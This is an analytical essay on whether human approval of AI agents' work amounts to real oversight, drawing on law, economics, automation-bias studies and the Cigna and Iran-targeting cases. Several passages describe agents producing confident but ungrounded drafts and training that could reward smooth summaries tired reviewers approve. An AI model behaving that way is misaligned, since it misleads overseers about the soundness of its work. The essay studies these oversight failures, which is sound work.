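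Some penalties come from professional regulators or put a lawyer's licence at risk. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the state bar after finding at least 46 hallucinations in his filings. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that an Ontario lawyer who used invented citations had to pay the profession's regulator C$31,150 in costs. An expert called that the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

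Lack of time can reduce the penalty. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was local counsel, a lawyer who handles the local side of a case for colleagues based elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. A grants officer who signed in a hurry might hope for similar treatment, though an officer whose director makes them hurry every day has a different excuse from one who hurried once.

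Buying a specialised research product does not remove the duty to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal tools that look up documents before answering. Current tools may well do better. The library also describes a new court rule that requires verification that the authorities cited in filings exist and are cited accurately.

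Holding the signer strictly to account works fairly well for this error, because a lawyer can find out in a minute or two whether a case exists. Checking that a real case supports the argument takes longer, because someone has to read it. Reviewing the museum's application is more like this, since the officer would have to compare the accounts with other documents to find the donation that the agent counted twice.

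Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, examined 114 US cases and found that the lawyers caught were overwhelmingly working alone or in small firms. A lawyer who works alone decides how long to spend on review and bears the consequences of any mistake. Larger firms may check more carefully, or they may settle the matter before a judge writes about it.

### Who may certify a patch

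The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has a similar rule for code. Every contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line to each proposed change to certify that they have the right to submit it under the project's licence. Under the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI agent must not add this line, because only a human can legally make the certification. The person submitting the change must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it.

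The Linux kernel's policy on AI-assisted code grew out of a 2025 meeting of maintainers and appeared with version 7.0 (It's FOSS, *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, 2026). Sasha Levin, who pushed for the policy, promised to write the rules down but not to enforce them. Patches made with AI help should also carry an "Assisted-by" tag, so maintainers can see which ones may need closer review.

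A contributor can test whether a patch works but will find it much harder to rule out that the model reproduced somebody else's licensed code. Taking full responsibility therefore includes a risk that even a careful reviewer cannot remove. Many contributors are paid to work on Linux, yet they certify the code in their own names. If an employer demands more patches than its developers can check, the policy does not directly affect the employer, though the employer may still suffer if the maintainers lose trust in its developers and start rejecting their work.

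### When the score is already the decision

Rule 11 and the kernel policy both treat the person who signs as the person who decides, but European data protection law does not always do so. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation might hope to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

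The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, dealt with a related tactic in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency for her data and for the deletion of some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her credit score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said it merely supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

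Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects the person. The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court noted that the regulation's introductory text uses the word broadly, to include measures as well as formal rulings, and concluded that calculating a credit score could qualify. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated.

The effect on OQ was harder to establish because the score affected her only through the lender's decision. The Court relied on the German court's findings that lenders drew "strongly" on the score and refused credit in almost all cases when it was too low. It concluded that producing the score in itself affected her significantly. The Court held that creating a score is already an automated decision when the score plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit.

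The Court also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, because it would not have decided anything. The lender could not explain it either, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates scores. OQ would have a right to an explanation, but neither company would be both required and able to give it. A rejected applicant at the arts fund could face a similar problem if the officer knew only the agent's recommendation and the software company said the recommendation was just advice.

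As a result, such scoring is unlawful, whether or not the person objects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with them, authorised by a law that protects their rights, or based on their explicit consent. Even then, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result. In a later case, in February 2025, the Court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that giving them a complex formula isn't enough.

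If the fund were in Europe, an individual artist could use Article 22, but the museum could not, because the GDPR protects people and not institutions. If a European fund bought rankings of artists from an outside company and its officers refused nearly everyone with a low rank, the ranking might already be the decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA, even if an officer signed each refusal. The result would depend on evidence of how officers used the rankings. In SCHUFA, the Court based its own finding on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

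SCHUFA leaves open how much review turns an automated recommendation into a human decision, particularly when the software and the reviewer belong to the same organisation. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

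How often a reviewer agrees with the software is, by itself, weak evidence of how carefully they review. On the figures assumed for the arts fund, the approval rate would be 96% with careful review and 98% with quick review. To tell the two apart, an inspector would need to know which files the officer opened and for how long.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, took a similar view in its guidance on AI and data protection. Reviewers should weigh the recommendation, consider other relevant factors and have the authority to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The organisation therefore has to keep the evidence, which is sensible because it controls the records.

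The regulator wrote this guidance under the UK's version of Article 22, which Parliament has since replaced. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". The act permits most solely automated decisions if people can learn about them, contest them and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A UK organisation whose reviewers approve everything therefore risks less than an EU one, and it may prefer to automate openly and have its reviewers handle complaints instead.

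The EU may also change its rules. The European Commission proposed revising Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the revisions, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council announced its agreed position on the package on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It must now negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Until the two agree on a final text, Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment still apply.

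### What the EU AI Act requires of an overseer's employer

Data protection authorities usually examine a human review after someone complains. The EU's AI Act sets conditions for human review in advance, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products and AI used in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) observes that most agents fall under the act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that assesses museums' applications for arts funding would probably not be high-risk.

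The act separates the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it in its work. Article 14, in the European Commission's current text, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and ignore or reverse that output. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a database, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive that requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

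*Article 26*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months and, in many cases, tell people that AI is helping to make decisions about them. The article sets no minimum review time or maximum number of cases, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A regulator could still argue that an overseer with three minutes per case lacks the necessary support, but nobody has tested this argument because the duty does not yet apply.

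The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start date of both articles without changing their wording.

| High-risk systems | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| AI in the eight listed areas | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems | Only after a significant change in design |
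| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

The exemption for older systems gives organisations a reason to install a system before the deadline and avoid redesigning it. The new regulation also softened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding. For some regulated products, the Commission can limit the design duties, including those in Article 14, where other EU law already protects people equally well.

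The AI Act requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this focus doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer alone controls much of that context, such as a daily target that makes an officer ignore the provider's on-screen warning.

Gardhouse and colleagues consider the act's oversight rules poorly suited to agents built to work largely without people. The rules fit an advisory agent better, because it stops to get a person's consent.

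### California's rule for insurers' doctors

A narrower California law, SB 1120, sets out what the review must involve. Since January 2025, it has covered health insurers that use AI to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that determination. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

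The law also bars the software from basing its determination solely on data about groups of patients, and it allows state regulators to inspect the software. The limit on group data matters because a doctor who sees only a summary drawn from other people's records has little basis for questioning the recommendation.

SB 1120 gives a regulator something more definite to check than the "necessary support" in the AI Act. If a doctor approved a denial without opening the patient's history, the insurer has not followed the required procedure, even if the denial was correct. The law sets no minimum time, but nobody can consider a long medical history in a few seconds. California separately imposes deadlines on insurers' decisions, so an insurer with too few doctors can't let requests pile up and has to hire more doctors or approve more requests to comply with both rules.

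Inspectors still need to check whether doctors read the records they open. A doctor can open and close a record without reading it, and a patient who receives a letter with the doctor's name on it has no way of knowing whether the doctor read the record.

### When the organisation has to pay

An approver may not have enough money to compensate a person harmed by a careless approval. Under vicarious liability, the employer must pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The injured person must show that the employee committed a legal wrong, such as negligence, and that it was closely connected with the job. Courts justify vicarious liability partly by arguing that the employer benefits from the work and is better placed to pay, insure itself and prevent future accidents.

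If the grants officer's careless approval gave someone grounds to sue, the fund could not avoid liability by showing that it had told the officer to be careful. The officer would be liable too, and being overworked is not usually an excuse, because courts measure care against what a reasonable person in that job would have done. In English law an employer can in principle recover the damages it pays from the employee, although employers rarely try.

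Vicarious liability depends on a person having done wrong, and software cannot commit a legal wrong. If the agent's error was not visible in the draft and the officer reviewed it with reasonable care, no employee did wrong, so the fund is not vicariously liable. The claimant would have to prove that the fund itself was careless, perhaps in choosing the agent or in setting the target. Employers are also usually not vicariously liable for independent contractors, such as the freelance writer who supplied the invented summer reading list.

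In one Canadian case, no employee approved the answer a customer received. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

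In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, over inaccurate information from its chatbot. Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything there. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it is an early sign that companies may struggle to avoid liability by blaming their software.

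If an employee had carelessly approved the chatbot's answer, Moffatt would probably have had a claim against the same company for the same amount. In such a case, an approver does little for the customer unless they catch the error. The company gains someone to discipline, and perhaps the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

Contracts can also put the cost of errors on the organisation. In 2025, under a contract worth about A$440,000, Deloitte Australia gave the federal employment department a report on an automated system for penalising welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, found that the report cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a generative AI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's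 substance and recommendations had not changed.

Deloitte's checks missed the errors, and the department published the report with them. The client dealt with the firm, so the firm lost the money, regardless of who inside it had signed off on the report. But Deloitte kept most of its fee, and a partial refund after an outsider finds the errors may cost less than checking every reference in every report. The damage to its reputation was probably the greater penalty, though it happened only because somebody read the footnotes.

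### Who has a reason to pay for review time

Employers can pass on some of these risks much more easily than others.

| Rule | Who faces the penalty | Employer's reason to allow more review time |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 | The lawyer and, normally, the firm | Strong when the court sanctions the firm too |
| Linux kernel policy | The contributor | Weak, beyond wanting its patches accepted |
| GDPR Article 22 | The organisation | Strong if a regulator can tell that review was token |
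| AI Act Article 26 | The organisation | Uncertain until someone defines "necessary support" |
| SB 1120 | The insurer | Strong if inspectors examine individual reviews |
| Vicarious liability | The employer as well as the employee | Strong where the injured person can sue |

Rule 11 requires courts to hold a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances, so a firm that overloads its lawyers risks its own money. But a referral to the state bar threatens only the individual lawyer's licence, and the firm can recover from that loss more easily than the lawyer can because it can hire someone else. Large personal penalties may make lawyers more careful without changing how much time their firms give them.

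In the legal commentary *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that laws require a human overseer without ensuring that the person is able to oversee. An overseer given a task that people cannot reliably perform will eventually fail at it. Htin would hold a deployer negligent if it put someone in charge of a high-risk system without designing the work around human limits. The deployer would have to train staff on how the system fails and, in some cases, slow them down. For example, a judge might have to write down their own reasoning before seeing a risk score.

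Htin builds on a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. For the arts fund, the precaution is to replace quick review with careful review, which would stop two more bad decisions in every hundred drafts. If each bad decision cost $18,000, careful review would save an average of $360 per draft. It takes at most 12 minutes longer, which costs $12 if the officer's time is worth $60 an hour. Careful review would therefore be worth its cost whenever the average bad decision did more than $600 of harm.

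On these figures the fund ought to pay for the time, but the formula includes everyone's losses, and a director watching the budget may consider only the fund's own. When the fund wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant loses a grant and the fund keeps the money. The applicant may have no claim, because courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. The fund then has a financial reason to catch bad payments but hardly any to catch bad refusals. SB 1120 partly corrects this imbalance for patients by requiring a doctor's review before an insurer refuses care.

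Htin also points out that the formula doesn't work when a person can't check the system with reasonable effort or expense, as with a tool that detects tumours from patterns no doctor can see. More review time would not help there. He would require developers to build systems that people can oversee, and would presume them negligent after an unexplained harm unless they showed they had followed a recognised standard for managing risk.

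Even where people can check the work, an employer may try to protect itself with paperwork. The fund could make the officer tick a box with each approval, confirming that they had read the whole file. After a bad payment, the director could use the form to blame the officer for a false statement. But if the officer had ticked a hundred boxes in a six-hour day, the same records would show that the director had reason to know the statements could not all be true.

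## When an approval counts as a decision

An officer who approves a hundred drafts in a day may not have decided any of them. The approvals are rubber-stamping if the officer never checked the drafts closely enough to find a reason to refuse. The approval rate is little evidence of this, and a better test is whether the officer would have stopped a bad draft.

Whether an approval counts as a decision depends at least on whether the approver has evidence beyond the agent's account, the competence to judge it, enough time, the power to refuse, and freedom from punishment for refusing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risks, names information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) adds that approvers should see objections to a recommendation and be able to ask for more checks. *Formalising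 Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) lists workplace pressure and a lack of courage among the reasons human review fails. It also cites Sterz and colleagues' condition that the reviewer must share the aims of the review. For example, an officer whose brother runs the museum could meet every other condition and still approve the draft without scrutiny.

### Five ways to approve the wrong grant

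The cases below are versions of the example in which the draft counts one of the museum's donations twice. In each, the officer lacks only one thing needed for a proper review.

Suppose the officer sees only the agent's summary of the accounts. The total is wrong but agrees with every figure in the summary, so even an hour of careful reading won't reveal the error. Asking the agent to double-check may not help, because it may repeat the same misreading. The officer needs to see the accounts themselves or be able to call the treasurer.

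An officer with the accounts open can still miss the error if they don't know that a museum may list a gift twice, once when the donor promises it and again when the money arrives. This kind of competence is narrower than a job title suggests. For example, Mitchell and colleagues mention experienced software developers who rely too heavily on an agent when it writes in a programming language new to them.

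An officer who knows what to look for but has three minutes can do only a quick review. More time helps only if the other conditions hold. For example, an officer who has only the summary gains little from spending a second hour on it.

An officer may also find the error and reject the draft, but the director may pay the grant anyway. The acting chairman in the humanities grants case was in nearly this position, although he also didn't know where the reasons had come from. Software can also limit the power to refuse. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish systems that a person can only allow to proceed or stop from those that let the person choose among several options or steer the work throughout. A driver, for example, might accept or reject a single route, choose among several, or have a say from the start in where and when to travel. A grants officer who can only approve or reject cannot offer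 a smaller grant, and may approve a flawed draft because rejecting it seems worse.

In the last version a refusal would stand, but the fund counts each one against the officer's daily target and requires a written justification for refusals but not for approvals. The officer notices something odd about the donations but doesn't pursue it. Refusing should take some effort, since applicants deserve reasons, but the fund has made it much harder than approving. Radiologists may face a similar imbalance. In the liability experiment described earlier, participants judged a doctor who wrongly overruled an AI far more harshly than one who wrongly agreed with it.

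### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners debating autonomous weapons began to call for "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person controls an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to processes that include machines and arrived at two conditions, tracking and tracing.

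A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant facts and to people's relevant moral reasons. Good results are not enough. One image classifier learned to distinguish wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, if the officer and the agent together would have sent the same letter whether or not the museum was eligible, the review process does not track eligibility, even if 95% of its letters are right.

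The officer needs independent evidence and time to respond to the facts, and the power to refuse for that response to change anything. An officer who fears a penalty may see a good reason to refuse but not act on it, and Fischer and Ravizza count coercive threats among the things that can excuse a person for this reason. The prospect of missing a target is a much weaker pressure than a threat, so it would excuse the officer less.

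Competence belongs more to the tracing condition, which requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The arts fund would fail this condition in the same way if the colleague who set up the agent knew that it often misread accounts, but the officer who answers for the grants did not.

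A person can also be responsible for a mistake because of an earlier decision, as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that users should check whether a system lets them do their duty, and that designers should make this check possible. An officer who learned on the first day that they could not access the files, and did not object, would bear some responsibility for later mistakes.

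This account does not require an approver. A system can track the reasons of its designers or of legislators, so a tightly limited, unmonitored payment program might be under meaningful human control while an agent with an approver is not. Control doesn't make a system good, either, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also leave open how reliably a system must respond to reasons, so the fund cannot use their account to decide whether catching 40% of faults is enough.

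### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied a similar problem in firms. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a principal, who has the right to decide, and a subordinate, who proposes projects. Either of them may learn how good each project is, but learning takes effort. The principal's expected payoff is

*u* = *E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B* − *g*(*E*)

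*E* is the probability that the principal becomes informed, *e* is the probability that the subordinate does, and *B* is what the principal's preferred project is worth to the principal. The subordinate's preferred project is worth on average a fraction *α* of that. The last term, *g*(*E*), is the cost of the principal's effort.

The first part of the formula covers an informed principal, who picks the project they like best. The second covers an uninformed principal, who sensibly accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because some projects are disastrous and a blind choice might land on one. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead and nobody gains or loses.

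Suppose, as an invented example, that *B* is 100, *e* is 0.9, *α* is 0.8, and the effort cost is *c* × *E*² ÷ 2, where a higher *c* means a busier principal. The principal does best by learning until the gain from a little more knowledge, (1 − *αe*) × *B* = 28, equals the added effort cost, *c* × *E*.

| | Principal with time to spare (*c* = 40) | Overloaded principal (*c* = 140) |
|---|---|---|
| Principal is informed and chooses | 70% | 20% |
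| Principal accepts the subordinate's proposal | 27% | 72% |
| Nothing happens | 3% | 8% |
| Principal's payoff | 81.8 | 74.8 |

Both principals have the same right to decide, but the overloaded one lets the subordinate decide 72% of the time. The payoff falls by less than a tenth, which may help explain why organisations tolerate overload. A more reliable subordinate also makes the principal less likely to become informed. With *e* at 0.95 and *α* at 1, the gain from extra knowledge drops to 5, and even the principal with time to spare would become informed only one time in eight.

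Aghion and Tirole found that urgency leads to rubber-stamping too, because a thorough check delays the project's earnings. They mention outside examiners who wait until a thesis is finished to get involved and then usually have to accept it. An officer who first sees a case when the agent's draft arrives is in much the same position.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the model to AI systems that choose which options managers see and how to describe the trade-offs. Managers may keep the right to sign off while the system gains real authority. For example, an agent at the arts fund could gain real authority by leaving out the option of a half-grant.

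### How an AI agent differs from a subordinate

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who is too busy to oversee subordinates closely loses control but gains initiative, because subordinates who expect to get their way work harder to find good projects. Aghion and Tirole concluded that a firm does best with more subordinates than would be profitable if their effort were fixed, because subordinates can trust an overloaded principal not to interfere. An AI agent presumably works just as hard whether or not the officer reads its drafts, so the arts fund would lose control without gaining initiative.

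Subordinates in the model also admit when they know nothing, because a bad project could hurt them too. A language model may write a confident draft anyway. If such a guess left the principal worse off by 50 on average, the cases in the table where nothing happens would become losses. The overloaded principal would lose another 4, and the principal with time to spare would lose another 1.5.

Human subordinates often prefer projects that bring them perks or promotion. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that most current agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, though imperfect alignment can still make them act in unwanted ways. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that whoever designs and configures the agent then holds actual control without formal authority, in a role that often escapes scrutiny. At the arts fund, that person is the colleague who defined "areas with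 little cultural provision" by distance from the nearest museum.

Mitchell and colleagues describe how agents could come to resemble self-interested subordinates without anyone intending it. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve smooth, confident summaries, training will favour such summaries whether or not the work behind them is sound. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not measure it in any agent now in use.

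An officer can also question a human subordinate to find out whether they understood the task. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that people pick up an organisation's wider purposes through conversation and shared experience. With an agent, someone has to write these purposes down beforehand, in a form people can inspect later.

### How often reviewers accept wrong advice

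The principal in Aghion and Tirole's model has good reasons to accept proposals without examining them, but automation bias can lead people to do this even when they have no such reasons. Several recent experiments have measured how often doctors follow wrong advice from an AI.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, first alone. They then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

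When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These are small numbers, and the researchers did not vary the sources at random, so harder questions may account for some of the gap. The result still suggests that documents chosen by the agent are a poor substitute for independent evidence. That is worrying for the grants officer, because a genuine page from the museum's accounts can appear to support a wrong total.

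Training does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. In it, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions one group received, while the other group got correct suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the flawed advice significantly lowered diagnostic reasoning scores, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The newsletter AI-Rx puts the scores at 84.9% with correct advice and 14 points lower with flawed advice. Everyone in the trial had the training, so the results can't show how much it helped.

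*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice 38 times (about 7%) and fixed an error because of correct advice 29 times. By that count, the advice did slightly more harm than good. Under time pressure, the experts abandoned correct judgements no more often, but their estimates seemed less accurate.

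Harm was much rarer in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial in which pathologists worked with and without an AI. The pathologists were more accurate with the AI, and its wrong advice misled them in only 12 readings (0.2%).

The 7% and the 0.2% are hard to compare because both depend on how often the AI was wrong. If an AI is usually right, even a reviewer who accepts everything will have a low rate of harm. The 0.2% is good news for patients, but it doesn't measure how many of the AI's errors the pathologists would catch. To measure that, researchers have to look separately at the cases in which the AI was wrong, as Chanda and colleagues did.

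### When review improves the result

A reviewer can do better with AI advice and still do no better than the AI alone. In the dermatology study, the advice clearly helped the physicians. But the published figures imply that the AI alone was right about 87.5% of the time on the 192 questions that three physicians each rated, compared with 82.6% for physicians who had seen its answers. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of questions. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of doctors working with language models, and the doctors did not clearly improve on the model alone in any of them.

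Reviewers seem to do better when they have information the system lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused some wrong scores in their risk-scoring tool. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could judge the case without the score. These were also real decisions, unlike those in the medical experiments.

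### Two arguments against relying on approvers

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, is more pessimistic. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. They struggle to judge an algorithm's advice and often override it in the wrong cases. Green argued that the policies also cause harm, because the promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system and to blame front-line staff when it fails. He would require the agency to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public could examine this case before the agency adopted the algorithm.

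Under Green's standard, the arts fund could not defend its agent by pointing out that an officer signs every grant. It would have to measure how many faulty drafts its officers catch. The Allegheny study counts against the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but it does not weaken Green's main demand. The county's staff did well with one tool and good records of their own. An agency without that tool or similar records would still need to test its reviewers.

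Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", so even a good reviewer is likely to get worse. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators have for the moments when it fails. After a year of reading summaries, an officer who used to work through accounts every week may be slower to notice that a donation appears twice. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people relied more over time on tools that gave direct answers and were then worse at noticing even obvious errors.

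Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns other kinds of automation, essay writing with chatbots, or developers' accounts of their own experience, so it does not establish how quickly people who approve agents' drafts lose their skills. Critics might also say that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. The reply works well for agents that stop at every step but less well for the grants officer, who can read a finished draft as a whole.

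Some of their remedies would also test the argument. Officers could record their own view before seeing the agent's, handle some cases without it, or receive drafts with planted errors. If officers caught fewer planted errors each month, the fund would have direct evidence that their reviews were getting worse. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff performance.

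### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, a large US health insurer, used a system called PxDx to check whether the tests and procedures on a claim were on the company's list of those acceptable for the diagnosis. Company doctors could then reject the mismatches in batches. ProPublica (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to reject 50.

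Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple code-matching software, not AI, and helped the company pay routine claims faster. It also said the system did not deny anyone care, because the review took place after treatment. Patients could still be billed for that treatment if their claims were denied.

The doctors who approved PxDx's denials had the same role as people who approve an AI agent's drafts, although PxDx was not an advisory agent. Approving 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and would have taken 10,000 hours at two minutes each.

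The 1.2-second average doesn't rule out a real decision. A doctor could in principle spend an hour on the matching rule, conclude that a certain diagnosis never justifies a certain test, and then reject a thousand claims that break the rule. The doctor would have decided on the rule but not on any of the patients' cases, because nothing in a patient's medical record could have changed the outcome. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the process would track billing codes, and it would track medical need only as far as the codes captured it.

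Whoever wrote the list therefore had most of the real authority, and the doctors provided their signatures. An insurer could openly have a doctor approve the rule and answer for it. But it could then no longer say that a doctor had reviewed each claim, and it would break any law that requires a doctor to consider the individual patient, as California's now does for decisions made with the help of AI.

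### Targets in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior US officials said the military used Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The system included Anthropic's Claude and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes.

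The US military says that people make the final decisions about what to strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said in June that a human makes the final decision, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

A rate of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long anyone took to approve each target, because many people can review targets at once and officials had been developing some of them for years. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that planners had added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, which left more to check. None of these reports gives the time an approver spent on each target.

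On the first day, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. The school had opened several years earlier and had its own website, as Air Force Times reported. Accounts of why the military attacked it differ:

- The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years before, but that the military missed the analyst's note and its systems did not share information.
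- Officials ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, according to three CNN sources cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.
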